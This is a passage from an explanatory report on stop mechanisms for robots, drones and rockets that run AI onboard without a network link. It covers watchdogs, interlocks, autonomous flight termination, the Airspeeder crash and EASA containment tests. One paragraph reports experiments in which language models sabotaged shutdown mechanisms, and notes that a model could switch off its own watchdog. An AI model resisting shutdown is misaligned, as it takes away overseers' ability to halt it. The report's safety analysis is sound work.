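# Stopping robots and drones that run AI onboard without a network connection

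## What it takes to stop a machine that runs its own AI offline

Many drones, road vehicles and robots carry the computer that runs their AI. An onboard model is an AI model that runs on such a computer without needing a remote server. A machine's link is its radio, cellular, satellite or cable connection to the people responsible for it, and an onboard model lets the machine keep working when that link fails. A drone inspecting a tunnel needs this, and so does a delivery robot in a street with poor phone coverage. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) write in *Physical AI*, a survey of robots that run on learned models, that a local model does not depend on the network but has to fit the machine's limits on power, heat and memory. Running the model onboard also removes the easiest way to stop an AI, which is to switch it off at the server.

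A company can withdraw an AI model from everyone at once if the model runs only on servers the company controls. The law professor Perez (2026) describes such a case in *The Law of Stop*. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. No user could keep a copy running. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) argue in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that shutting down AI that stays inside data centres is technically fairly straightforward, but that doing so is much harder, and perhaps impossible, once the AI has spread across personal computers and other scattered hardware.

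If a remote model controls a robot, the host can also stop the robot by switching off the model, though with a short delay. Many robot models compute a batch of future movements at once. π0, for example, predicts 50 actions at a time, and the robot carries out the first 16 or 25 before it needs a new batch. According to Gao and colleagues, that is 0.8 or 0.5 seconds of motion. Without the server, such a robot runs out of instructions within a second. A robot with an onboard model keeps producing its own instructions, so even if the manufacturer closes the customer's account and shuts down every server it owns, the machine will keep driving or flying until its battery is empty, something blocks its way, or an onboard mechanism halts it.

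A machine that runs its AI offline needs a stop mechanism on board, and often it has none. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept for analysis, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop was possible in principle but absent, the technical means to halt the system was usually missing in cases of physical harm, while legal authority was usually missing in cases of informational and economic harm. The percentages are approximate because incident reports are an incomplete sample and language models can misclassify them.

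### Where to cut the chain from sensor to motor

Sensors such as cameras and laser scanners measure the surroundings. The onboard model turns those readings into a target, such as a speed, a heading or a gripper position. The autopilot, a low-level computer with its own software, keeps the vehicle stable and converts the target into settings for the motor drives, which feed current to the motors. Gao and colleagues describe a typical layout in which the model runs on a graphics chip or similar processor, a small microcontroller checks the targets, and the drives regulate the current.

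Engineers can break this chain at any point, with different results. Losing a sensor doesn't stop the machine by itself, because the model keeps computing from poor data. Ending the model's program is also a weak measure on its own. Perez points out that in software agents, the model only produces output and the ordinary program around it turns that output into action, so that program is the place to impose a halt. The same distinction applies well to machines. On a drone, the surrounding program is the autopilot. When the model's commands stop, the drone hovers, lands or holds its last speed, depending on the autopilot's configuration.

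A gate between the model and the autopilot can block commands while both keep running. Gao and colleagues describe a version in which each batch of actions has an expiry time and the gate blocks any actions that have expired. Other designs switch from the AI to a simple, well-tested fallback controller when a monitor flags the AI's behaviour as unsafe.

At the far end of the control chain, a drive can remove torque from its motor, or a switch can disconnect the motor from the battery. Both methods work whatever the upstream computers are doing, but they are crude. Without motor power, a wheeled robot on level ground rolls to a halt, but a multicopter falls.

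### Trigger, device and safe state

Every stop has a trigger, a device and a safe state. The trigger is the event that starts the stop, the device physically carries it out, and the safe state is the condition the machine should reach, such as parked, landed or standing still. It helps to consider them separately because each can fail even when nothing is wrong with the other two.

A person at the machine, a command received over a link, or a rule stored on board can trigger a stop. The person uses an emergency stop. Under the international standard ISO 13850, as Perez quotes it, a "single human action" starts the stop, which overrides every other function. A command needs a working link, so only an onboard rule can stop a machine that is out of reach and out of contact. The best known is the lost-link rule, which sets in advance what the machine does when its link fails.

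A stop device does nothing unless something triggers it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Perez reports that riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. The man died ten days later. Instruments don't guarantee a response either. At DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms sounded in the control room, but the staff attributed them to a familiar and harmless fault, and the gas release killed four workers. An onboard rule can also fail to trigger a stop, because it covers only the conditions that its designers thought of and that the sensors can detect.

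The safe state can be hard to define. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from more than a hundred AI scientists and officials, lists this among the reasons off-switches are difficult. It gives the example of a system driving a car, which cannot simply shut down because something else has to take over the driving. A legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may topple.

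The safe state also has to last. In July 2013 an engineer left an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, held by too few hand brakes and by air brakes that needed a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. Perez uses the case to show that regulators had to govern how a train is kept stopped as well as how it is brought to a stop. Similarly, a robot that needs continuous power or a working computer to stay in a safe state is safe only while that power or computer keeps working.

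### Watchdogs, interlocks and dead man's controls

A watchdog is a timer or second processor that acts when it stops receiving a regular signal, called a heartbeat, from the computer it monitors. The computer sends a heartbeat several times a second, and each one resets the timer. If the software crashes, a cable works loose or the computer loses power, the heartbeats stop arriving and the timer runs out. Its output then changes, which opens a relay or signals the motor drives to stop, even if nobody has noticed the failure.

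*ZeloS* (2025) describes a research vehicle for automated driving in which the main module and the drive modules act as watchdogs for each other. Each drive module reports its status to the main module. If one reports an error or sends nothing for longer than a set time, the main module sends a stop command to all the drives. A drive module that receives no commands from the main module within the time limit stops by itself. An independent lower-level layer can also remove torque from the drives, and a person can trigger it with a switch on the vehicle or a certified wireless emergency stop.

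The timeout has to balance stopping quickly against stopping unnecessarily. *Athena* (2026) describes a tracked rescue robot whose remote emergency stop cuts power if no message arrives for 300 milliseconds. At 15 km/h, a vehicle travels 1.25 metres in that time, before braking begins. A much shorter timeout would halt the robot whenever the radio dropped a few messages. The designers switched the stop a thousand times in each of five settings, including through a building wall at 12 metres, and it worked reliably. The worst-case delay roughly doubled a person's reaction time, but this excludes the 300-millisecond timeout because they measured how long power took to come back on.

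A watchdog cannot detect a bad decision made by a computer that is working normally. A robot that picks up the wrong cup, to use an example from Gao and colleagues, may not set off any system alarm.

An interlock prevents motion or power unless a set condition holds. On a fenced robot, for example, the closed gate presses a switch, and current through the switch energises the coil of a contactor, a heavy relay that connects the motors to their supply. When the gate opens, the coil loses its current, a spring pulls the contacts apart, and the motors lose power. A light curtain, a row of beams across an opening, can replace the gate. Some interlocks leave the power on. ISO/TS 15066, the specification for robots that work alongside people, allows a robot to hold still under monitoring while a person is present and to resume automatically afterwards under defined conditions. Both kinds of interlock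 are narrow and dependable because they test one physical condition, regardless of how good the AI's plan is.

A dead man's control stops the machine when a person lets go of it. Gripping the handle closes a switch, and current through the switch holds a relay closed. If the person faints, trips or drops the handle, the relay opens and the machine stops. Unlike an emergency stop button, which someone has to press, as the escalator case shows, this control works even when the person can't act. The drawback is that someone has to hold the handle the whole time the machine is running.

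In their usual fail-safe form, all of these devices stop the machine when they lose a signal, so a broken wire stops it just as a real emergency would. This causes some needless stops, which engineers generally accept.

### The stop categories of IEC 60204-1

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the motion and to the power.

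| Category | Motion | Power to the motors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Uncontrolled stop | Goes off immediately |
| 1 | Controlled stop | Stays on until the machine has stopped, then goes off |
| 2 | Controlled stop | Stays on |

A category 0 stop suits a machine whose controller may be the problem because very little has to be working for it to succeed. Category 1 relies on the controller during braking, and category 2 also relies on it while the machine is stationary. An emergency stop should generally be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment. Gao and colleagues note an exception when keeping the power on prevents a further hazard and something monitors the standstill.

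Walking robots are hard to fit into these stop categories. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a test cell that deliberately avoids a category 0 stop, because a two-legged robot falls over without power. The paper only tentatively likens the cell's stop to category 1. Whether and when the power goes off depends on the robot's internals, which are outside the part of the chain that the designers could certify.

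### A worked example: OpenPodcar2

*OpenPodcar2* (Soni, Waltham and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving research vehicle built at the University of Lincoln from a hard-canopy mobility scooter and around 7,000 US dollars of new parts. The vehicle carries a person at up to 15 km/h. A depth camera feeds a computer, typically a laptop on the vehicle, whose software builds a map, detects pedestrians and plans a path. The computer sends speed and steering commands through the vehicle's own wifi router to a control board named R4, which sets the motor driver. When the laptop is on board, none of these steps needs an outside network.

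A heavy relay sits between the motor driver and the drive motor. Whenever the vehicle is operating, an experimenter riding in it or walking near it holds a trigger on the end of a wire. Letting go breaks the circuit of the relay's coil, which opens the contacts and cuts the motor's current, whatever commands the laptop or motor driver sends. An electromagnetic brake left over from the original scooter then engages because it has lost current. A person's hand triggers the stop, the relay and brake carry it out, and the safe state is a vehicle at rest with its brake on. Holding that state takes no power, a property the train at Lac-Mégantic lacked. The cut-off does not depend on the robot software or the R4 board's firmware.

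A separate software stop allows gentler halts. If the software network on the laptop fails, a driver program sends a stop message to the R4 board. Soni and colleagues say this works only while the low-level systems still function. The board also runs a heartbeat check and cuts power if the expected devices are no longer connected. In manual driving, the driver must hold down a button on the gamepad, which prevents an accidental knock from causing movement. The path planner also commands zero speed when it predicts a collision.

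The layers are less separate than they appear in that list. According to the build instructions, the handle and the software stop both switch the same power relay, so if its contacts stuck closed, presumably neither would work. The relay also cuts power only to the drive motor; steering has its own driver and supply. Still, the design is a clear improvement on the first OpenPodcar, which kept the scooter's original motor controller. On that controller, a non-zero voltage meant "stand still" and zero volts meant fast reverse, so without extra protection, a lost signal could have sent the vehicle backwards at speed.

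### Four sources of trouble

A stop mechanism may have to work despite a fault or interference from an outsider, the operator or the AI itself, and a design that handles one of these can be useless against another.

The ordinary case is a fault, such as a worn contact, a crashed program or a flat battery. Faults are harder to handle when they affect both the machine and its safeguard. Gao and colleagues warn that the model and its monitor can fail together if they share a power supply, memory or position estimate. The remedy is segregation, which means building the stop so that a failure of the control system cannot disable it. OpenPodcar2's handle is segregated from the software in this sense, but its software stop is not.

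An outsider can jam the link by drowning the signal in interference, or spoof it by sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. Some attacks target the AI's inputs. In simulated tasks that Gao and colleagues review, a small visual patch in the camera's view cut robots' success rates by up to 100%. Other attacks target the stop mechanism. In 2017, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They found it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. An outsider may also want to cause a stop. Perez cites a software agent that shut itself down and deleted its files on the orders of a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop command therefore needs some proof of who sent it.

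The operator, the person or company running the machine, has physical access to it and sometimes a reason to weaken the stop, since halts cost money and false ones are a nuisance. The reason can also be safety. Washington's transit authority long left its escalator stop buttons unadvertised because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider. OpenPodcar2's handle doesn't protect against an operator who weakens the stop, because it relies entirely on the operator's hand.

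The AI itself may also act to prevent its own shutdown. Song and colleagues list this as a further difficulty for off-switches, and there is experimental evidence for it. Perez reports tests by Schlatter and colleagues on thirteen language models, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs in order to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The tests used contrived situations on computers, with no robots. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios, the rate of resisting shutdown was about 16%, among the lowest of the misbehaviours it covered. Nobody knows how often machines in the field resist shutdown. Perez concludes that instructions and training are not enough, and that a stop must rely on controls the AI cannot alter, disable or get around. Whether a machine has such controls depends largely on its wiring and permissions. A model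 that can only request a speed cannot close OpenPodcar2's relay once the person has let go, but a model that shares a computer with its own watchdog could switch the watchdog off if it has permission to end other programs there.

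## Rockets that end their own flight without a command from the ground

A rocket's termination system serves only to end the flight, by cutting thrust or destroying the vehicle. For about half a century, it acted only when a person on the ground sent a radio command. Many US rockets now carry a version that needs no command. A computer separate from the one that steers the rocket checks the rocket's position against a list of rules and can end the flight if the rocket breaks one. Neither computer needs an AI model, but rockets are still a useful place to start because this system works without a radio link and does not depend on the steering computer it may have to override.

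### The safety officer and the destruct command

Under the older arrangement, a safety officer at the launch range watched the rocket and compared its track with limits set beforehand. If the rocket strayed and threatened people, the officer sent a destruct command by radio, and a receiver on board set off explosive charges. Defense Daily's *Air Force Eyes Autonomous Flight Safety For All Space Launches* lists the equipment: telemetry (measurements the rocket radios down), radars, optical trackers and antennas for the destruct command. The officer needed tracking data to know where the rocket was and a command link to destroy it. Keeping a rocket in radio view could take several stations along its path.

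This ground equipment was expensive to staff and maintain. General Stephen Purdy, who commanded the Florida range, estimates in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo* that a launch needs about 16 range systems if it relies on a destruct command from the ground, and about five if it uses an onboard system. NASA began developing a prototype onboard system after a White House review of the launch ranges in 2000. Besides saving money, it wanted to launch from places with no range equipment and to respond faster to faults.

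A SpaceX Falcon 9 made the first operational use of a system that can end a rocket's flight without a command from the ground on 19 February 2017, when it flew the CRS-10 mission from Florida's Eastern Range (Herman, 2017, *Air Force Eastern Range innovates, expedites access to space*). The military ranges later set 1 October 2025 as the deadline for rockets to switch to such systems.

Three months after that Falcon 9 flight, on 25 May 2017, Rocket Lab lost its first Electron rocket because of a weakness in the older arrangement, which relies on a command from the ground. Four minutes after the rocket launched from New Zealand, at an altitude of 224 km, ground equipment temporarily lost contact with it, and range safety officials followed their procedure and ended the flight. Rocket Lab's statement, which SpaceNews published, says the rocket was healthy and on its planned path. A contractor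 had failed to switch on error correction in a device that turned radio signals into position data, so the data reached the officials badly corrupted. Rocket Lab's own receivers did not have this problem, and the fault disappeared when engineers replayed the recorded signal through correctly configured equipment.

Electron's termination system worked. It shuts down the rocket's engines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ground equipment problem marred Rocket Lab test flight in May, review says* (2017). The officials also acted correctly on the information they had, since a rocket they can't track might be heading anywhere. The problem was the trigger, which depended on misconfigured equipment on the ground.

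### From the rule file to the destruct command

*Autonomous Flight Safety System*, a set of NASA slides by Simpson from about 2010, describes the prototype behind the US approach. Well before launch, range safety officials set the rules for that flight, which are of only a few kinds, and engineers write them into a configuration file.

| Rule | What the unit checks |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Whether a value such as speed exceeds its limit |
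| Boundary | Whether the rocket, or the point where it would land, has left a corridor or entered a forbidden zone |
| Gate | Whether the rocket or its landing point has crossed a line between two points |
| Moving gate | Whether the rocket or its landing point is ahead of or behind a line that itself moves |
| Green time | How long the rocket has flown without valid tracking data |

The landing point in these rules is the instantaneous impact point, where the rocket would come down if its engines stopped now. If we ignore air resistance and the Earth's curvature, a rocket at height h that is climbing at speed u and moving forward at speed v lands a distance v × (u + √(u² + 2gh)) / g ahead, where g is 9.8 m/s². For example, a rocket 30 km up that is climbing at 700 m/s and moving forward at 700 m/s would land about 124 km ahead. If its engines add another 20 m/s of forward speed in the next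 second, the landing point moves about 3.5 km further on. The landing point can therefore cross a coastline long before the rocket does, and a delay of a few seconds matters. Simpson warns that an impact point calculated without air resistance is too simple for safety decisions, so a real system needs a better estimate than this formula gives.

Breaking a rule does not have to end the flight, and rules can depend on one another. For instance, a rule might apply only after the first stage has burned out. Simpson's team tested the rules on a core set of 20 simulations covering two rockets. The simulated faults included failing to tilt over after liftoff, tumbling, and losing all data at the moment of launch.

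Before launch, someone has to confirm that the unit on the rocket holds the approved file. In *Autonomous Flight Termination System (AFTS)*, Parker (2019) leaves this check to people, who also confirm that the range is clear and the weather is acceptable. A common method is to compute a checksum, a short number derived from a file's contents, and compare it with the approved file's checksum. This catches a wrong or damaged file, but not a mistake in the approved file itself.

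One such mistake occurred in March 2007, when the prototype flew as a passenger on SpaceX's Falcon 1 rocket, with no power to destroy it. NASA's *Autonomous Flight Safety System*, a progress report on the project, describes a setup error that made the unit time the moving gate's position from second-stage ignition instead of from launch. One of the unit's two processors had also wrongly concluded, because of a GPS fault, that the second stage had ignited. As a result, the two processors issued destruct commands at different times.

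In flight, the unit gets its position from its own sensors. A GPS receiver computes position from satellite signals, and an inertial measurement unit measures acceleration and rotation without any outside signal. The unit uses both because GPS can drop out and inertial estimates drift. Early tests showed why one GPS receiver is not enough. On a small research rocket in April 2006, one receiver lost its signal at liftoff and didn't recover it until after the flight, while a second receiver from another maker tracked throughout. After the Falcon 1 test, NASA decided to use measured acceleration to detect when a stage ignites or burns out.

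The unit then repeats the same steps while the rocket is under its control. It validates the sensor data, settles on one estimate of position and speed, works out the phase of flight and evaluates the rules.

Under the green-time rule, the unit waits before ending a flight when it loses tracking data. It keeps a countdown of how long the rocket can safely fly without the data, and the flight continues if valid data return in time. Safety analysts can base that time on how quickly a rocket that turned in the worst direction could endanger people, so it is shorter near a populated coast than over open ocean. Green time serves the same purpose as the procedure that ended Electron's flight, but it doesn't require the data to reach the ground.

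When a rule requires termination, the unit sends a command to arm the firing circuit and then another to fire it. On a large rocket, the charges typically break open the propellant tanks, which ends the thrust and scatters the fuel.

### Two units and a tie that fires

A US rocket with this system carries two redundant units, so that it can still be stopped if one unit breaks. In Simpson's prototype, the charges fire on a majority vote of the processors. A tie counts as a vote to fire, so in a system with two processors, either one can fire the charges. Dedicated circuits count the votes, which limits the damage a software fault can do. While crews work near the rocket on the ground, the design guards against accidental firing with four separate blocks between the power source and the detonator.

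The prototype also has a watchdog, a circuit outside the processor that monitors a regular electrical pulse from the safety program.

Commercial termination systems for uncrewed rockets are designed above all to fire when they must. NASA (2023) describes the result as a "fail-destruct" system rather than a fail-safe one. With astronauts on board, an accidental firing would destroy the rocket before the escape system could carry them away. NASA therefore requires that no combination of two faults can set off the charges when that would kill the crew.

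Certifying all of this from scratch for every new rocket would be slow, so the US system divides the software in two. The government supplies the core, known as the Core Autonomous Safety Software, which evaluates the rules and decides whether to end the flight. The rocket's developer writes the software around it, often called the wrapper, which reads the sensors, passes their data to the core and turns the core's decision into electrical signals. Developers can change sensors or processors without changing the certified logic. They still have to test the wrapper thoroughly, because the core can make the wrong decision if the wrapper gives it the wrong position.

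The rocket still sends telemetry by radio but no longer needs it to end the flight. Parker says telemetry is still used to follow the flight, review it afterward and investigate mishaps. NASA's own unit had flown operationally by December 2019, after hardware qualification, software certification and eight shadow flights, in which a unit rides along but cannot fire the charges.

### What happened when Starship's system fired

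Several flights of SpaceX's Starship, the largest rocket yet flown, have publicly tested the onboard safety system. On its first full flight, on 20 April 2023, the rocket left its planned path, lost altitude and began to tumble. The system issued a destruct command by itself. The FAA (2023), which regulates US aviation and licenses commercial launches, wrote in its letter closing the investigation that the rocket broke up only after "an unexpected delay".

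The letter doesn't include the length of the delay, but SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said it was nearly a minute (Fortune, 2023). In a statement reprinted by Tesla Oracle, SpaceX said that all the detonators fired as expected and that the rocket broke up 237.474 seconds after engine ignition. The rocket therefore stayed in one piece for much of a minute after the charges went off, and the system would have passed a test that checked only whether the detonators fired. SpaceX had to complete 63 corrective actions, including further analysis and testing of the safety system, which SpaceX says it has since improved and requalified.

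On Starship's second flight, in November 2023, the safety system was separate enough from the flight computers to keep working when they had a fault. The upper stage lost communication between its flight computers, and all six of its engines shut down on command. The safety system then ended the flight at 7:10:55 a.m. under its rules, according to FAA findings quoted by MyRGV, a Texas news site.

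On 16 January 2025, fires in the rear of Starship's upper stage shut down all but one of its engines and then cut off communication, a little over eight minutes and 20 seconds into the flight. SpaceX's report, carried in SatNews' *New year. New ship. New lessons* (2025), says the safety system was fully healthy at that moment and the ship had not yet broken any destruct rule. The ship broke apart about three minutes later, as it fell. SpaceX's post-flight analysis indicates that the safety system had triggered by itself and that the ship broke up as the termination system's designers expected.

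The outcome didn't depend on an officer deciding what to do about a ship that had stopped sending telemetry, or on the ship's command receiver surviving the fire, as it would have under the older arrangement. The evidence for the last three minutes is less direct than for the earlier flights, because no telemetry reached the ground, but the FAA oversaw the investigation and accepted its findings on 31 March 2025. Kelvin Coleman, a former head of the agency's commercial space office, told ProPublica that the FAA had confirmed before the next launch that the safety-critical systems worked as designed.

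### A false alarm inside the rocket

Moving the decision on board removes the sort of fault that ended Electron's flight, but a similar fault can occur inside the rocket. Kairos, a small rocket built by the Japanese company Space One, has a similar autonomous system. The system worked as intended on the rocket's first flight, in March 2024, when it destroyed the rocket seconds after liftoff because the first-stage motor was underperforming, as SpaceNews reports.

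The safety system ended the third flight, on 5 March 2026, about 69 seconds after liftoff at an altitude of 29 km, although Space One had found "no significant abnormalities" in the flight or the onboard equipment, according to GMA News. Space One announced on 30 August that the probable cause was static electricity, which had built up on the rocket and created electrical noise that briefly interrupted communication inside the safety system, according to sorae's *スペースワンが「カイロス」3号機の飛行中断について原因究明結果を報告* (2026). TECH+'s *カイロスロケット3号機の失敗原因が判明、静電気対策とリセット機能の不備か* (2026) also points to a shortcoming in the reset function, which suggests that the system did not recover properly from a fault that should have been temporary. Space One plans better protection against static and equipment that tolerates more noise.

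A brief loss of data destroyed or disabled two apparently healthy rockets, Electron and Kairos 3. For an uncrewed rocket over the sea, stopping a healthy flight is the less serious mistake, because it loses the vehicle and its satellites, while failing to stop a dangerous flight could kill people on the ground.

### Why rockets are a favourable case

The safety unit relies almost entirely on measurable numbers. It can use a rocket's position, speed and predicted landing point to determine whether people are in danger, regardless of why the rocket is off course. A similarly short list of measurements isn't enough for a household robot, which can stay within its permitted area and speed and still pour something harmful into a glass.

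Launch ranges also try to keep people out from under the flight path, so there is usually somewhere for the pieces to fall. A delivery company could hardly ask a city to do the same for a drone, and even for rockets the protection is incomplete. When Starship broke up in January 2025, the FAA closed the airspace below only after the explosion, and ProPublica found that at least 11 planes were inside it. They cleared the area within 15 minutes. An Iberia flight with 283 people aboard, short of fuel, later crossed the closed zone at its own risk and landed safely. SpaceX says all the debris fell within the area planned for it, but that area included inhabited islands. Via Satellite (2025) reports that the FAA confirmed one case of minor damage to a vehicle in Turks and Caicos, with no public injuries. Before Starship's ninth flight, in May 2025, the FAA closed a corridor reaching 1,600 nautical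 miles from the launch site, which it said could affect 175 flights or more.

Destruction is also an acceptable safe state for an uncrewed rocket, because wreckage on the seabed needs no power, working computer or further supervision. Few other machines can safely be destroyed, and termination devices on small drones generally cut the motors or release a parachute instead.

The rocket company has an interest in loose limits, since every termination destroys one of its rockets, but range safety officials decide what the limits are. After the April 2023 flight, SpaceX also had to show the FAA that it had carried out its corrective actions before it could fly again. Critics doubt that the FAA is independent enough. The Air Line Pilots Association's safety chair, Steve Jangelis, told the agency that its double duty to promote the space industry and protect air travellers was "a direct conflict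 of interest". The FAA allowed Starship's eighth flight while the investigation into the seventh was still open. Even so, rocket companies face more outside oversight than most robot operators, who answer to nobody outside their own company about when their machines must stop.

A forged command can't destroy a rocket that has no receiver for destruct commands, but an attacker could still jam or spoof the GPS signal, which arrives by radio. Inertial sensors help the unit detect a false position and keep working for a while without GPS. The green-time rule ends the flight if the unit goes too long without valid tracking data, so an attacker who can't steer the rocket might still cause its destruction.

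Simpson lists the safety unit's independence from the vehicle's systems "as much as practically possible" among the main design policies. The unit has its own sensors and processors and takes its rules from a file fixed before launch. If a developer replaced the guidance software with an onboard model, the model could steer the rocket badly or even deliberately off course, but it could not fire the charges or stop the unit from firing them unless someone had also given it access to the unit's rules, sensor data or firing circuit.

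## Separate shut-off devices on civil drones

On 4 July 2019, a pilot on the ground lost control of a 95 kg drone during a display for about 200 guests at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England. The drone, the Alauda Airspeeder Mk II, was a battery-powered quadcopter three metres long. It was a three-quarter-scale version of a racing aircraft that its Australian maker, Alauda, planned to build for a human pilot. It had a radio-controlled kill switch meant to stop the motors if the pilot lost control, but the switch had no effect, and the drone climbed into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick.

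A drone that runs an AI model onboard may need a small termination system that works separately from the flight controls, like the one on the Airspeeder, which ran no onboard model.

### The flight at Goodwood

The crew tested the kill switch before takeoff, and it worked. According to *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), a report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, the drone levelled off without a command from the pilot about 65 seconds into the flight. He told the colleague beside him, who tried the kill switch, but it had no effect.

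The drone then followed its lost-link rule, which froze the throttle at its last setting and used motion sensors to keep the aircraft level. It was climbing at the time, so it kept climbing for more than four minutes, until the battery ran down. It reached about 8,000 feet, fell, and hit a wheat field 40 metres from occupied houses and 700 metres outside its permitted area. Nobody was hurt, although a public event with 35,000 visitors was under way about two kilometres from the aerodrome. The drone hit the ground with roughly 24,800 joules of energy. A blunt 5 kg object dropped from three metres can kill with about 140 joules.

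Alauda gave a different account in its report to the regulator, filed 48 days later, saying that the crew had decided against using the switch because the drone was over the crowd. The chief pilot later confirmed to investigators that this was wrong. The AAIB concluded that the link between the pilot and the drone had failed, probably because of radio interference or a fault on board. It couldn't tell which, partly because the drone carried no flight recorder.

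### Why the kill switch was weak

As designed, the kill switch was well separated from the flight controls. It had its own battery and receiver and operated at 433 MHz, while the pilot's transmitter used 915 MHz. When triggered, it opened a relay that cut power to the flight controller, so the motor drives received no commands and the motors stopped. A crew member triggered it by typing a command into a laptop that had a bare transmitter board hanging from it by a USB cable.

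Alauda had wired the relay to stay closed if the kill switch lost power, so that a broken switch would not bring down a healthy drone. OpenPodcar2's fail-safe works the opposite way, stopping the vehicle if a wire breaks. Because the Alauda switch's radio was one-way, the crew could not tell if the switch broke or went out of range after takeoff until they tried to use it.

Nobody had checked the kill switch's reception over the flying area, either. The day before, the crew had carried the control box around the boundary, but they measured only the pilot's link. They had also taken the box out of the drone, so the test could not show whether the aluminium frame blocked the signal.

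The onboard part of the switch was a prototyping board with loose jumper wires, and the failure of any one wire would have disabled the switch. The board shared a box with the flight controller. The crew had moved that box from a second Airspeeder, which had made a hard landing the previous day, and nobody inspected the circuit boards first. A specialist who examined the electronics found that they failed every class of the industry's workmanship standard, including the one for non-critical products.

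After the crash, investigators found the relay and a battery lead detached from the kill switch's board. Once they reattached both, the switch worked every time. The parts may have come off on impact, so it is still unknown why the switch failed in flight.

The AAIB thought it would have been safer for the kill switch to trigger automatically when the drone lost its link. Alauda's procedure instead gave the pilot time to regain control, which could save the aircraft. An automatic trigger would have helped if the switch was working but out of radio contact. If a wire had come loose inside the switch, the trigger would have helped only if the relay had also been wired to open when the switch failed.

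The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) had approved the flight the day before without meeting the company or inspecting the drone. It relied on a written safety case that contained several untrue statements, including one that Australia's regulator had assessed the aircraft's airworthiness. The AAIB addressed 13 of its 15 safety recommendations to the CAA. Among other things, it recommended that the CAA ask for radio surveys from operators whose safety systems rely on a radio link, set minimum standards for those systems, and examine an unfamiliar drone and watch it fly before authorising it. The AAIB also asked the CAA and its European counterpart to adopt design and reliability standards for every drone that could hit something with more than 80 joules of energy.

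### Segregation under the European method

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides the surroundings of a riskier drone flight into zones. The drone is allowed to fly in the operational volume. The ground risk buffer is a margin on the ground around that volume where a crash is tolerable. The adjacent areas lie beyond the buffer and might include a town. If a crash there would be much worse than one closer in, EASA's containment rule, Light-UAS.2511, requires that no single failure can take the drone past the buffer.

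EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2511 Containment* (2022) describes a fairly simple way to meet this rule by adding a termination system separate from the flight controls and putting it through a set of tests. This method is meant for flights in the lowest two of the six levels on the European risk scale, and generally for drones no more than three metres across. The authority that permits the flight can accept a declaration that the device complies. Manufacturers can use another approach, but they then need a design verification report from EASA, according to sUAS News' *EASA publishes AMC for “enhanced containment” provisions* (2022).

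If a person triggers the device by radio, its receiver must be independent of the one that receives flight commands. The two links must also use separate frequency bands, so that interference on one band is less likely to block both links. If both links use mobile networks, EASA recommends different providers. The trigger on the ground must keep working even if the pilot's control unit fails or behaves erratically.

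An automatic trigger needs its own position data. If it relied on the drone's main GPS receiver, a fault in that receiver could make the drone appear to be inside its permitted area while it flew away, and the termination system would not activate. EASA does not require a different technology, so a second receiver of the same type is enough. This removes the most obvious single fault, though both receivers still share some weaknesses, such as poor satellite reception.

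The two systems may share only their power supply. If the supply fails completely, the motors stop and the drone comes down inside the permitted area, so the termination system isn't needed. A supply that delivers the wrong voltage is more dangerous because it could disrupt the flight controller and damage the termination system while the motors keep turning. EASA therefore requires designers to ensure that such a fault cannot cause both failures.

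The pilot must also be able to tell when the termination system is unavailable. The Airspeeder's kill switch would have failed this requirement, although it would have met several of the requirements for separate parts.

Some manufacturers objected to the method when EASA consulted on it. According to EASA's *MOC Light-UAS-2511-01 Comment Response Document*, Azur Drones argued that flights already approved had shown no safety problem that justified the extra restrictions. Others asked EASA to accept drones designed so that no single failure could take them out of their area, even without an add-on device. EASA agreed that such a design could satisfy the rule but said proving it would take a more complex demonstration than a simple declaration allows. Another commenter wanted a competent third party to verify every device. EASA kept the declaration and made outside verification optional. The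 Airspeeder's safety case shows the risk in that choice, since a declaration can be wrong if the tests behind it are poor or the people making it are dishonest.

### Forty activations and what they can prove

The device must activate correctly at least ten times in a row on a bench before anyone installs it. Once installed, it must do so at least ten more times with the drone on the ground, as far from the transmitter as it will ever operate. This second set of tests could have exposed the reception problem that the Airspeeder's crew never looked for.

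Flight tests come next, though they are optional for drones under 900 grams. Testers activate a radio-triggered device ten times while the drone flies towards or away from the transmitter and ten times while it flies across that path, at the drone's minimum and maximum heights and at several distances. To avoid wrecking a drone each time, they can record the signal that would cut the motors without letting it do so. If any test fails, they have to find the cause, make any necessary changes and repeat the tests, starting with the bench tests.

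That makes at least 40 activations, all successful. EASA treats a device that passes the full procedure as having a failure rate below 1 in 100, but 40 successes are weak statistical evidence for that rate. A device that failed 1 time in 20 would still have about a one-in-eight chance of passing all 40.

Testers must also activate the device on one drone as many times as they expect it to be activated over its whole life, including routine checks. For a drone in regular use, this could mean hundreds of activations. These tests provide good evidence about wear in the relay, but weaker evidence about radio reception in flight.

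The crew must check the shut-off device before the first flight of each day at a site. The operator records failures and must tell the authority if they exceed one per 100 flight hours.

### Why 1 in 1,000 times 1 in 100 may not be 1 in 100,000

EASA's calculation starts with how often a drone goes out of control. At the second risk level, it assumes that this happens less than once in 100 flight hours. Most such drones crash where they are, and EASA assumes that escapes from the permitted area are at least ten times rarer, so they happen less than once in 1,000 hours. The termination system then has to fail as well:

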